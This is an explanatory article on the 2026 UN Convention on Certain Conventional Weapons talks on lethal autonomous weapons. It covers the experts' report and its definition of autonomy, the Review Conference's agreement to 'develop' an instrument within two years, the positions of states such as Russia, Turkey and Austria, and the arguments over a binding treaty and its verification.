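The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch summarised the report the following week for the committee preparing the next conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His summary uses none of the four disputed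 adjectives, so it does not show whether the group restored "explainable" on the last day of talks.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood its definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that, they have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they specify a category such as "tanks" and the weapon decides which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. Such a category closely resembles the ICRC's target profile.

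At the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. She added that nobody should read it as requiring states to share source code or training data. On that reading, outsiders would have no right to the material they needed to check a state's claims about a weapon.

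### Two years to "develop" an instrument

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to these weapons. It builds on earlier resolutions that passed by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 votes to 3 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a further resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

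Such majorities matter less in Geneva, where the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on one, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

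The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that diplomats argued for hours overnight about a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

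The parties reached agreement before dawn on Saturday 21 November. A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Rain Liivoja of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security told reporters that nobody wanted the decision but everyone could grudgingly accept it.

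The decision creates no new restrictions by itself. For now, armed forces have to follow the IHL rules that already bind them and any policies their governments adopt.

### The arguments about a treaty

Russia told the preparatory committee in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide its form. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. Turkey likewise holds that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Countries that already have the technology are also reluctant to accept constraints, according to Head Topics.

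Austria answered that leaving control to each state would produce many different interpretations and undermine the law. It also argued that more discussion without a definite aim would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve, and that the technology is spreading too fast to wait. The UN human rights office fears that criminals and non-state armed groups will get autonomous weapons that target people unless states ban such weapons.

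Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons. But the rules are general, and each army decides for itself how much testing gives it adequate grounds, when an update needs a new review and how long a drone may search. Outsiders can rarely check these decisions. A treaty could make some of the measures in the Geneva text mandatory, such as limits on time and area and reviews after material changes. It could also require logs, if states took up Utrecht's suggestion, and none of these duties would require anyone to explain a neural network.

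The claim that autonomous weapons could protect civilians is a poor argument against banning unpredictable ones, because that ban would still allow a weapon that reliably spared civilians. It is a stronger argument against banning autonomous weapons that target people, since that ban would apply however well a weapon performed.

Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. An inspector can't tell from the outside whether a gun needs a sailor's approval to fire, and a crew can change the setting in seconds. A treaty could still be useful without inspectors, and the convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has none. But those lasers had few defenders, whereas armies at war now see autonomy as a way to keep drones flying despite jamming.

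Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have strong terms, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and several European states near Russia have since left the mine ban. A treaty inside the convention might bind the main producers of autonomous weapons, but only to terms that all of them accept. The experts' recommendation on legal force, due by 2028, will also need the producers' consent.
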